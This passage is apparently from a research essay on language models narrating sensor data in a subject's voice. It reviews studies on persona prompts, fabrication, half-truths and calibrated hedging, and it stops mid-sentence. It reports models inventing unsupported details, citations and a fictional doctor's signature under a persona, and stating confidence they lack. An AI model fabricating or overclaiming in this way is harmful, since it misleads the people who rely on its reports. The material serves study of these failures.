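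The designers left the electrodes and their black box in plain view, and most adults surely recognise that a tree didn't compose the English sentences, though reader studies would have to establish what readers actually believe about such texts. But recognising the convention doesn't help anyone tell which details were measured and which were invented. A fable about a fox and some grapes needs no such sorting because everything in it is invented. In the invented wolf example, the 11 kilometres come from GPS fixes and the pups have no source in the data, but the narration presents both in the same voice. A reader who knows that wolves can't write may still believe that this one swam a river at two in the morning.

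Fiction can also contain assertions about the real world. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1975 that novelists only pretend to make assertions, but he noticed that some parts of a novel can still be right or wrong about the real world. If Sherlock Holmes took a geographically impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington Station, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake, because those places exist. The wolf's river and the air temperature likewise come from the real world, so readers are entitled to rely on them.

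Whether a text is a report or a story also depends on how its makers present it, and stories aren't usually advertised as based on live measurements. Greally insisted that the Talking Tree "isn't a gimmick" and imagined farmers talking with their crops to learn exactly what the crops need. A farmer who irrigates a field because of such a conversation is treating it as a report. A developer who relies on the sensors to make the text credible can't then call it fiction when someone checks it against the sensor readings.

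There is a simpler problem with the defence. A story can go beyond its record whether or not anyone asserts it. Calling the wolf's diary fiction answers the charge of lying. It doesn't turn the pups into collar data. What it can do is make the discrepancy harmless, provided that nobody uses the diary to learn about this particular wolf. If the makers say that the readings only inspired the story, the defence seems to me*—*

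as it would have to Sidney—sound.

A better argument for the first person is that it draws attention to things people ignore. Greally hoped to "make people care again", and Positive News reports more than 100 conversations with the trees. Neither its article nor Antonov's interview includes any measurement of what visitors learned or did afterwards.

The robot diary from Tokyo provides some numbers. Online participants watched a video of the walk, and some also read a diary. One kind of diary described the robot's interactions with the researcher, and the other only the scenery. Participants then rated the robot on a seven-point scale centred on zero:

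| Statement | Video only | Scenery diary | Interaction diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel safe around this robot" | 0.29 | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| The robot seems to understand human speech correctly | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The robot seems able to communicate its will | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The diaries evidently made people feel better about the robot, though they didn't improve every rating. The rise in the speech rating, from 0.49 to 0.90, is less welcome. The researcher had typed to the robot, and its software only sorted the messages into types, so the diary may have made people overestimate what it could do. A warmer impression can come partly from a false belief like this. The evidence here is suggestive at most, because the rise is about twice its standard error and is on one of 21 statements.

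Neither this experiment nor the RONAR study isolates the effect of the pronoun. Both Tokyo diaries used "I", and Ichikura and colleagues did not test a third-person version. The benefits may come simply from having a readable account.

### True sentences that mislead

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines terms that help distinguish the ways a narrator can mislead, with or without saying anything false. In its notation, $B_a\sigma$ means that speaker $a$ believes the statement $\sigma$, $C_{ab}\sigma$ means that $a$ communicates $\sigma$ to hearer $b$, and $I_a$ means that $a$ intends something.

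| Act | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | $C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\neg\sigma \wedge I_aB_b\sigma$ | Stating what one believes false, so that the hearer believes it |
| Bullshit | $C_{ab}\sigma \wedge \neg B_a\sigma \wedge \neg B_a\neg\sigma$ | Stating something without believing it true or false |
| Withholding | $\neg C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\sigma \wedge I_a\neg B_b\sigma$ | Not stating what one believes true, so that the hearer doesn't believe it |

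A *half-truth* is more elaborate. In their example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. This is true, but he believes that the company is nearly bankrupt and that his income won't be stable. He expects and wants her to infer that his income will be stable, and says nothing to prevent it. Every half-truth involves withholding, because the speaker keeps back the fact that would prevent the false conclusion.

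Applying these definitions to a sensor narration requires deciding who the speaker is. The wolf communicates nothing to the reader, and whether a language model has beliefs and intentions is disputed. One way to avoid the dispute is to stipulate that the narrator "believes" exactly what the record entails. Supported claims then count as sincere, contradictions meet the belief condition in the definition of lying, and unsupported claims, such as the waiting pups, count as bullshit. Sakama and colleagues connect this last category with Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence, which is close to what faithfulness requires.

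Withholding and half-truth are harder to handle because both definitions require an intention, most likely the developer's. Suppose a tree's voltage changes just as the sun comes out and a visitor arrives, and the narrator says, "My signals changed when you came near." This is a half-truth in the full sense if the developer believes sunlight caused the change but wants visitors to think the tree noticed them. It isn't if the developer believes the tree did notice, even though the visitor gets the same idea.

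A definition that doesn't depend on the developer's state of mind is more useful for judging texts. Applying the idea to generated text, van Deemter defines it as truthful output from which the hearer infers something false. By that standard, the sentence about the signals is a half-truth if the tree didn't notice the visitor, whatever the developer thought. The journal entry "I spent four hours in a pub" is also a half-truth if the journal's owner works behind the bar and readers conclude that the owner was drinking, although the owner, unlike the tree, can explain.

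Checking each sentence for entailment won't catch these cases. In classical logic, adding a true premise never removes a conclusion, but readers draw conclusions that they would abandon if they learned one more fact. For the tree, that fact could be that the sun came out at the same moment. A checker therefore has to test whether any omitted fact would change what a typical reader infers. For sensor data, it should also test for inferences that are merely unsupported, such as that the night was uneventful while the wolf's fixes were missing.

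In *"Lying" in computer-generated texts*, a summary of their handbook chapter *Lying and computational linguistics* (2018), Van Deemter and Reiter argue that some omissions are right as well as inevitable. They give the example of a system that summarises information about sick babies for friends and family, which probably shouldn't tell a grandmother with a heart condition that the baby may die.

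The example depends on the fact that the grandmother can do nothing for the baby and the news could harm her. A cheerful message from a pet's collar that leaves out a worrying temperature reading might also spare the owner some distress, but the owner is the person who would have to call the vet.

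## What a persona changes in the text a model writes

Developers often get a model to write a wolf's diary with a single line in the prompt, such as "You are a wolf." Deleting that line would remove the overclaims if the role causes them, but would change little except the pronouns if they come from the model's general habits. Models already invent causes for unusual days in students' phone data without being given a role, so we need to know how much a role adds. The most informative experiment so far compares answers to the same requests with and without a role.

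### The same request with and without a role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, started from real conversations in which a user gave a chatbot a role and then a task, such as writing a heart failure guideline as a cardiologist. (This is a different group from the Ji and colleagues who divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic.) The researchers made two versions of each request that differed only in the role. They added one to three rules, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase, and used the same rules in both versions. Eight models answered, and one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, also played the user in every conversation, for up to five turns. Each model had about 2,680 conversations across the two versions.

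A program checked whether the answers obeyed the added rules. For everything else, Qwen3.5-397B was the main judge. It answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response, and the share of passes was converted to a score from 1 to 5. The score closest to faithfulness, *non-fabrication*, falls when a response includes statistics, names, citations, web addresses or quotations that the conversation doesn't support. *Expert depth* rewards reasoning that a specialist would use.

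The table gives the change when the request included a role, in percentage points of each scale:

| Model | Obeyed all added rules | Non-fabrication | Expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | -24.53 | -2.45 | +19.81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | -26.95 | -1.60 | +18.45 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | -27.06 | +0.05 | +19.61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | -28.93 | -0.67 | +19.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | -20.06 | +0.91 | +7.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -16.97 | -0.95 | -0.22 |
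| Gemini 3 Flash | -29.29 | -1.59 | +10.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -30.14 | -0.84 | +1.02 |

Every model broke the added rules much more often when it had a role. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, followed them in 89.4% of cases without a role and 60.1% with one. Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the text, such as required words, forbidden words and length, and less for rules about its outer form, such as a title. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern for German salary data and no commas in the reply. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it also explained the pattern and noted that it had no commas, but the explanation contained four.

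This result may matter more for sensor narration than the non-fabrication score does. The obvious defence against invention is a prompt rule about the body of the text, such as "mention only what the sensors recorded". Ji and colleagues didn't test such a rule, because a simple program couldn't check it. But if a role weakens it as it weakened the rules they did test, the persona would cause overclaims by making the model less likely to follow it.

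Non-fabrication scores hardly changed. They fell in six models and rose in two, and the fall for Qwen3.5-397B could be due to chance. In direct comparisons, reported for six models, the judge preferred the response with a role on this measure only 22 to 36% of the time. A direct comparison counts a slight difference as much as a large one, so these percentages can be far from 50% even when the average score falls by only a point.

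The size of the drop also depends on the judge. On 200 pairs of responses from one model, the average drop on the five-point scale was 0.02 with the main judge, 0.05 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.16 with GPT-5.4 and 0.20 with Claude Opus 4.8. The table's figures come from the main judge, which gave the smallest drop. Human annotators agreed with that judge only moderately on this score, so Ji and colleagues rely only on the direction of the change.

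### What "mediated by elaboration" means

Responses with a role were also longer. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length from the four Qwen models, the average drop in non-fabrication, 0.06 on the five-point scale, became a rise of 0.05. A regression that adjusted for length left a drop of 0.009, indistinguishable from zero, but length explained almost none of the rule-breaking.

Ji and colleagues conclude that elaboration mediates the fall in non-fabrication. The role leads the model to write at greater length and in more detail, and each extra detail is another chance to make something up. Because length is part of how the role has its effect, adjusting for it doesn't show that the role is harmless. Suppose a plain report of the wolf's night makes ten claims, one of them unsupported, and a diary makes twenty, two of them unsupported. The rate is the same, but the diary has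 twice as many inventions. The adjusted result is some reassurance to a developer who holds every text to 100 words, but not to one who lets the model write freely.

The researchers also sorted 321 fabrications by type, all from Qwen3.5-397B when it was given a role. They affected 7.3% of its responses. Unsupported statistics accounted for 32.7% and named entities or institutions for 25.2%, followed by technical resources, studies and web addresses. There is no matching count for responses without a role, so these figures don't show how the role changed the fabrications.

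In one extreme case, a user asked for a medical case study with references to images that didn't exist. The model refused when it had no role, but as a "Medical Researcher" it wrote the study and, over the conversation, added an unsupported journal reference and the signature of a "Dr. A. Vance". Its non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 without the role to 2.6 with it. Much of this difference comes from attempting the task at all, since a refusal contains no claims that could be fabricated. A model narrating sensor data faces a similar choice between admitting that data are missing and continuing the story.

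Inventions also persisted through a conversation. In the four Qwen models, non-fabrication scores dropped by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and hadn't recovered by the fifth. The scoring method explains part of this, because each score covered the whole conversation so far, so an invented study in the first answer still counted in later turns. Responses with a role scored lower than those without one at every turn, although the two conversations differed after the first turn. This is a concern for designs like the Talking Tree, where earlier conversations shape later answers.

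It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a wolf. Ji and colleagues describe the roles as professional or social, and their printed examples are jobs such as cardiologist, data scientist and analyst. They removed tasks that depended on the role, which would probably have excluded a request for a wolf's diary. Their non-fabrication score would also miss the typical errors of such a diary, because "I was hungry" contains no statistic, name or citation. A narrator with little reason to cite journals could therefore invent a feeling in every sentence and still score well.

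### Personas in tests of knowledge

Other experiments test whether a role changes how accurate a model's answers are. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues conclude in *Playing Pretend* (December 2025) that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. Ji and colleagues cite it among several studies that found the effects of personas on test scores to be small or hard to predict.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a larger effect in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Before building PRISM, a method that uses a persona only when it helps, they tested 12 personas on six small models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a model without a persona correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36,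 but it miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematics expert.

The loss in accuracy varied greatly between models. With an expert role matched to the subject, Mistral-7B slipped from 59.8% to 58.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. Llama got 21.8% of the social science questions right, which is worse than guessing among four options. This suggests the role disrupted how the model gave its answers, not just its recall.

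A narrator needs to read the data in its prompt more than it needs to recall facts from training. The closest task in the PRISM study is extraction, or finding information in a supplied text, which a judge model scored out of 10. A matched expert role raised Llama's score from 5.55 to 7.20 but lowered Mistral's from 8.98 to 6.25. These opposite results give no basis for predicting how a role would affect another model's reading of a GPS log.

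Hu and colleagues also report that personas help models follow a format, whereas Ji and colleagues found that roles make models break formatting rules. Most of this conflict probably comes from how the two studies measured formatting. The judge in the PRISM study rewarded responses that looked professional, such as an email with a subject line and numbered questions. Ji and colleagues' program tested only whether a response followed a literal instruction. A role can therefore make a response more like an expert's document while making it less likely to follow instructions. Ji and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a sensor narrator because "Do not mention feelings" is a literal instruction.

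In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, changed the opening of the prompt, and counted how often the answer became wrong. The "truthful" openings demanded accuracy, the "realistic" ones resembled ordinary requests, and the "persona" ones came from characters such as a nervous grandmother.

| Model and question set | Realistic | Truthful | Persona |
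|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.73% | 3.97% | 4.05% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.21% | 5.32% | 4.85% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.94% | 4.94% | 5.93% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.07% | 8.24% | 8.97% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 10.59% | 11.86% | 12.57% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.16% | 9.67% | 12.52% |

The persona openings produced more errors than the truthful ones in five of the six rows, but never by more than three percentage points. They also described the questions as difficult, which could account for part of the difference. More importantly, the grandmother asks the question and the model answers as itself. The experiment shows that changing the voice of the prompt can make a model miss a question it otherwise gets right, but it doesn't test what happens when the model speaks as someone else.

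### Errors while playing a character

*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which models speak as characters. Ten of the 20 characters come from established works, and the researchers invented the other ten. Half have English dialogue and half have Chinese. Models had to supply 7,181 replies in conversations with other characters. For the invented characters, a hallucination was a conflict with the information in the prompt, which is close to unfaithfulness. For the established ones, it was an error about the fictional world, which the model should have learned about in training.

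GPT-4o's rates were between 0.5% and 2.0%, depending on the language and the type of character. Qwen3-32B's rate on established English characters was 13.7% when it reasoned before replying and 6.7% when it didn't. Reasoning raised the rates of all three Qwen3 models in every category, but it lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's rates on Chinese characters, from 3.8% to 2.1% for invented ones and from 4.5% to 2.4% for established ones. Extra reasoning therefore can't be relied on to keep a narrator faithful to its data, but it doesn't always make the narrator less faithful.

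These rates may be too low, because the judge's main task was to choose the better of two replies, and a reply was counted as containing a hallucination only if the judge's explanation mentioned one in both of two comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that models make errors in character, and that some make many more than others. But they ran no version without a role, so their results don't show whether playing a character caused the errors.

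### How a subject's voice could add claims

None of these experiments had a model use sensor data to speak for an animal, a plant or a machine. The explanations below are hypotheses, but they predict different results, so experiments could distinguish between them.

A story told in a character's own voice calls for feelings and motives. *Wild Narratives* (2024), a study of animal chatbots, cites fiction such as *Black Beauty* and Kafka's *Investigations of a Dog*, and describes how first-person narratives let readers experience the world through a character's senses and emotions. A model given the role of a wolf probably draws on books like these, in which the animal rarely acts without a reason.

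*Controllable Narrative Rendering for Enhanced Assisted Writing* (2026) describes a fiction-writing system with explicit rules that associate cold with isolation, acceleration with tension and slowness with reflection. Applied to a collar's readings, these rules would lead the system to narrate -4 °C as loneliness. Most models have no such explicit rules, but they may have learned similar associations from the same kinds of stories.

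Stories also need characters. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) examined AI-generated stories based on scientific papers and found that invented authors and affiliations were the most frequent and disruptive fabrications. The model may have invented the wolf's pups for a similar reason. If this hypothesis is right, a vivid third-person story should contain nearly as many inventions as a first-person one.

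It also implies that the choice of character matters. *FURINA* includes an invented character, Zero, a man without emotions, and a model playing him calls feelings "an inefficient data stream". A model playing a wolf with a similarly dry manner might claim fewer feelings than a talkative model writing a neutral report. But the benchmark's criteria penalise flat, robotic replies and favour emotionally resonant ones. If developers train models towards similar preferences, the models will play the wolf as emotional by default.

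A second possibility is that a narrator has to bridge gaps in time. A report can state that no fixes arrived between 00:30 and 04:00, but a wolf that says "I don't know where I was" sounds as if it has lost its memory, so the model may invent a swim to fill the gap. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, that a model's internal representations of narrative help it supply what a text leaves out. The paper suggests disabling those representations to test whether the model becomes less likely to produce false or unsupported continuations. If narrators do bridge gaps, first-person texts should contain extra claims mainly about the hours without data, and more of them when the gap is longer.

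*AI-generated podcasts* (2025) describes uploading an empty PDF to NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into spoken conversations. One of the artificial hosts invented a memory of being so absorbed in a phone that it walked past a friend. The hosts often say "I" and "we", but the author found no other example of a host claiming an experience, so a conversational first person evidently doesn't always lead to invented experiences.

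The first-person voice could also strengthen claims by dropping their source. "The collar recorded 5.1 hours of activity" attributes the measurement to an instrument and leaves open what the wolf was doing. "I was busy for five hours" omits the instrument and interprets the activity as being busy. This change needs no extra words, so a length limit wouldn't prevent it. It would appear even in a short, plain diary, where the other explanations predict little difference between "I" and "the wolf".

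Writing in the first person doesn't by itself force a writer to invent anything. *Narrative Variations in a Virtual Storyteller* (2017) presents Fabula Tales, a program that stores a story's content separately from how the story is told. It can tell the same story about a startled squirrel in the third person or the first. A language model doesn't keep the two separate, so an instruction to say "I" can change the content of what it writes as well as the wording.

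### A test with four prompts

No published study appears to have compared the number of unsupported claims in first-person and third-person narrations of the same sensor record. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examines 72 chatbot responses to ambiguous social situations, half to first-person accounts by someone involved and half to third-person accounts from outside. The responses used cautious words but still favoured one interpretation in 33 of 36 first-person cases and 30 of 36 third-person cases. A difference of three responses is weak evidence, and the study varied the grammatical person in the user's message, not in the model's response.

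The missing experiment would be fairly simple. For each record, a model would write four texts:

| | Plain | Expressive |
|---|---|---|
| Third person | "Describe the wolf's night in a factual style." | "Describe the wolf's night in a vivid style." |
| First person | "You are the wolf. Describe your night in a factual style." | "You are the wolf. Describe your night in a vivid style." |

All four prompts should contain the same rule about staying within the data, since otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the rule. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) has a suitable rule in its prompt, which tells the writer to use only the given facts and not to "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize". The prompt also requires every fact to appear, which a diary doesn't need.

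The texts should all be about the same length, perhaps 150 words, within 10%. A persona may add claims partly by making the text longer, so the researchers should then repeat the test without a length limit. The first run would measure the effect of the voice at a given length, and the second would measure what users of an unrestricted system would receive. Some records should have long gaps and others none, and the subjects should include a robot and a tree as well as a wolf.

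Keeping the annotators blind takes more care, because they can tell from the word "I" which prompt produced a text. One person could split each text into claims and put them all in the third person, so that "I was hungry" becomes "The wolf was hungry". Someone else, seeing only the claim and the record, would then label the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and note whether it concerns a feeling, a motive or a gap. The rewritten claims must keep words such as "probably". Rewriting also hides any difference in meaning between "I was cold" and "The wolf was cold". To measure that difference, the researchers could change only the pronouns in some third-person texts, as Fabula Tales does with its squirrel, and have separate annotators label both versions.

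Let $u$ be the average number of unsupported claims per text, with subscripts for the person (1 or 3) and the style (P for plain, E for expressive). The effect of the first person is $u_{1P} - u_{3P}$ in plain texts and $u_{1E} - u_{3E}$ in expressive ones. The difference between these effects,

$$(u_{1E} - u_{3E}) - (u_{1P} - u_{3P}),$$

shows whether the first person does more harm when the style is vivid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain texts average 0.5 unsupported claims in the third person and 0.7 in the first, while expressive texts average 2.0 and 3.0. The first person then adds 0.2 claims to a plain text and 1.0 to an expressive one, but the vivid style adds 1.5 even without it.

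The experiment wouldn't have to be large, because it would compare texts about the same record. If the difference between two such texts has a standard deviation of two claims, about 125 records would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a claim at the usual 5% significance level. At four texts per record, that is 500 texts per model. Detecting a difference between the plain and expressive effects would take more records.

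Existing evidence gives some reason to expect that style will affect faithfulness more than the pronoun does. Models given a role added more detail, and this extra detail seemed to account for most of the extra fabrication. Training on plain sentences removed most unsupported claims from third-person descriptions. If vivid third-person texts prove almost as unfaithful as vivid diaries, replacing "I" with "the wolf" would help little, and developers should ask for a plainer style instead.

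## Putting uncertainty into words

A plainer style would remove some of a narrator's inventions, but the record would still leave things open. The invented wolf changed banks during three and a half hours without location fixes, and a careful model might write, "I think I crossed the river around two." This is better than stating the time as a fact. But "I think" doesn't tell readers what the doubt is about, and it could be about any of these:

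- The sensor: the collar recorded no positions between 00:30 and 04:00, and every position it did record has an error margin.
- The inference: even exact readings can fit several explanations, so five hours of activity might be hunting, travelling or play.
- The model: it may have misread the record, or it might write "around three" if someone ran it again.

Better reception would reduce doubt about the sensor, and video would reduce doubt about the inference. A stronger model would reduce only the model's own mistakes. *Mixing Modes* (2024), a study of ways to communicate uncertain data, similarly notes that a *hedge*, such as "might" or "possibly", can reflect either uncertainty in the data or the writer's uncertainty about the data.

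A hedge in the first person can also be read as a statement about memory. A human who says "I think I crossed around two" is reporting an imperfect memory, so readers may imagine a wolf that remembers the river but not the hour. The record contains nothing about the wolf's memory, so a hedge meant to make the sentence more honest can add an unsupported claim.

### What "likely" means

"I think" is also vague about how strong the doubt is. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that such phrases have no numerical value, which makes it hard for users to judge the model's confidence. One solution is a fixed scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with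 uncertain information*, built a weather text generator on guidelines from the World Meteorological Organisation, with these bands:

| Probability | Wording |
|---|---|
| above 0.99 | extremely likely |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | very likely |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | likely |
| 0.55 to 0.69 | probable - more likely than not |
| 0.45 to 0.54 | equally likely as not |
| 0.30 to 0.44 | possible - less likely than not |
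| 0.10 to 0.29 | unlikely |
| 0.01 to 0.09 | very unlikely |
| below 0.01 | extremely unlikely |

The two scales already disagree about an event with a probability of 0.68, which is "likely" for the IPCC but only "probable" here.

Suppose the wolf was equally likely to cross the river at any moment in the 3.5-hour gap. The chance that it crossed within half an hour of two o'clock is then 1/3.5, or about 0.29, which is "unlikely" in the table. "I probably crossed around two" would therefore be an overclaim, even though no other hour in the gap is more likely. "I crossed between half past midnight and four" needs no hedge, because it covers the whole gap.

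Readers don't have the table in front of them, and they interpret the words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people. "Possible" was the least stable word. Some people took it to mean a probability near zero and others near 50%, and the average was about 37%.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher probabilities than people do. Their average for "possible" was about 51%. If a model writes "possibly hunting" for an even chance, many readers will think the chance is much lower.

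*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models assign the same expression of uncertainty a higher probability when they believe the statement it qualifies. People do this too, but much less. This is a risk in systems like Plantbot, where one model passes text to another. A wolf's "possibly hunting" could become "probably hunting" two steps later simply because wolves hunt.

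### Weather reports and hospital summaries

Text generators handled uncertain data long before large language models. Gkatzia and colleagues compared their scale-based system with one that imitated television forecasters. For sunny intervals and a 30% chance of rain, the scale-based system called rain "possible - less likely than not", while the imitation wrote "Mainly dry with sunny spells" and left the risk out. In a game where 442 players used the forecasts to decide where to send an ice-cream vendor, players did not do significantly better with either style. However, players who saw text with graphs won 44% more than those who saw graphs alone.

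Portet and Gatt's *Towards a Possibility-Theoretic Approach to Uncertainty in Medical Data Interpretation* addresses a problem closer to the wolf's, in software that summarises data about babies in intensive care. In their example, a reading at 10:25 shows a baby on a type of ventilation that needs a breathing tube, and one at 11:22 shows a type that rules out a tube. Nobody has recorded the tube's removal, so the software infers that it happened between the two readings, much as two location fixes on opposite banks show that the wolf crossed the river.

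The software represents this with *possibility theory*, which gives each claim $A$ two values between 0 and 1. The possibility $\Pi(A)$ measures how compatible the claim is with what is known. The necessity $N(A)$ measures how far the evidence rules out the opposite:

$$N(A) = 1 - \Pi(\neg A)$$

If every moment in the wolf's gap is fully possible, "I crossed before two" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, because crossing later is also fully possible. "I crossed before four" has a necessity of 1. Unlike the calculation that gave 0.29, this one doesn't require an assumption about which times are more probable.

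Portet and Gatt then propose using necessity to choose the hedge. A claim with a necessity of 1 gets no hedge, one above 0.6 gets "must", and one below that gets "may", unless it is too uncertain to mention. In the same example, nurses also suctioned the baby's mouth, and the necessity that this overlapped with a period of unstable heart rate and oxygen was 0.68. In the resulting text, the suction "must have caused" the instability.

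But 0.68 measures only whether the two events overlapped in time. A rule based on medical experience then infers cause from overlap and gives that inference the same number. The tube's removal certainly overlapped with the instability, so the text calls it the cause without a hedge. Readers therefore see the doubt about timing but not about the inference. A wolf narrator with the same design would write "I must have been hunting" whenever it was nearly certain about when the wolf moved.

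The choice of words also needed testing. In a later study, Gatt and Portet (2015), in *Multilingual Generation of Uncertain Temporal Expressions from Data*, gave speakers of English, French and Maltese short stories with uncertain times. Participants rated how certain a statement was and then chose a wording for it. These are the average necessity values behind the English choices:

| Wording | Average necessity |
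|---|---|
| definitely | 0.96 |
| no hedge | 0.85 |
| must | 0.83 |
| possibly | 0.14 |
| may | 0.07 |

People evidently leave out the hedge even when they are only fairly sure, and "must" is hardly weaker than a plain statement. Gatt and Portet argue for hedging uncertain relations between events rather than omitting them, because readers may take an omission to mean that no relation exists.

### Calibration as a number

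A scale fixes what a word should mean, but we still need to test whether a narrator uses it correctly. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts claims into groups, or *bins*, by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of claims in the bin that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated narrator scores 0.

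Suppose a narrator makes 100 claims. It states 60 of them with a confidence of 0.95, and 45 of those are right, a share of 0.75. It states the other 40 with a confidence of 0.70, and 28 are right, a share of exactly 0.70. The error is

$$\frac{60}{100}\,|0.75 - 0.95| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.70 - 0.70| = 0.12.$$

All of the error comes from the claims that the narrator presented as nearly certain.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful hedges. Since 73 of the 100 claims are right, a narrator that attached "73% likely" to every one would have an ECE of zero, but readers couldn't tell which claims to doubt. Researchers often report the *Brier score* too, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. The narrator in the example scores about 0.22, which is worse than the 0.20 or so it would get by always saying 73%. Even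 if its two confidence levels were perfectly calibrated, they would barely improve on 0.20, because the claims stated at 0.95 were right only slightly more often than the others.

Both measures require someone to know which claims are right. A calibration figure for a sensor narrator would therefore mostly cover claims about readings and behaviours, and would not test claims about feelings, which most need hedging.

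### Do models know when to hedge?

Early work asked models to state their confidence outright. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to express confidence in its answers to maths questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models without such training did badly. Most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and the average expected calibration error of older models such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was above 0.37. The paper attributed this to models imitating the way people talk about confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that current models also learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right.

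Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned from stated percentages to ordinary hedges. They argued that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should show this in its wording, and found that the models of the time were poor at doing so.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and 10 sets of questions, covering subjects such as general knowledge, science and maths. They scored a response with $N$ claims by

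$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

A judge model rates $\text{dec}(A_n)$, how decisive claim $A_n$ sounds, from 0 to 1. For $\text{conf}(A_n)$, the model that made the claim answers the same question 20 more times, and the judge checks what share of those answers support the claim. If the wolf swims in 5 of the 20 answers and uses a bridge in the other 15, the confidence is 0.25. "I swam" has a decisiveness of 1, so it scores only 0.25, while a hedge that sounds 30% certain scores 0.95.

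The final score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without instructions to express doubt, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 and often didn't hedge at all. With the best of several simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Liu and colleagues then had a language model write longer instructions, which described the model being tested as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On one set of trivia questions, these raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

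By the same arithmetic, a model that sounded half certain about everything would also score about 0.75, so the score alone can't show that the hedges fell on the right claims. Liu and colleagues also tried to improve hedging with personas. Across five models, adding a persona changed the score by 0 to +0.05, and adding a set of personality traits changed it by -0.04 to +0.04. None of these characters was an animal, but the results give no reason to expect that giving a model a character will by itself make it hedge well.

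These studies call wording "faithful" when it matches how consistent the model's own answers are, whether or not the sensor record supports the claim. If the model says the wolf has pups in all 20 drafts, its confidence is 1, and "My pups were waiting" gets a perfect score. For a sensor narrator, the model's own uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for uncertainty about the inference from the record.

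Results from 2026 suggest that newer models' stated confidence is still poorly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A narrator with this pattern would hedge about the wolf's position, which is easy to read from the data, but state its motives as fact. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. Stated confidence is least informative in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

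Part of the trouble may be putting doubt into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal representations contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that this information was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. The similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 would mean they coincide. Adjusting the internal representations to bring the two together reduced the calibration error.

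A simpler measure is to let the model say "I don't know". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only a confident error should count as a hallucination, because an admission of doubt warns the reader. They audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that 35% defined it this way. Of 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate confident errors from other errors, but only 4 said they had.

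Kim and colleagues also asked two models factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases. When a model's original answer was wrong, they sorted the question by what happened across all versions. Adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" changed the shares considerably:

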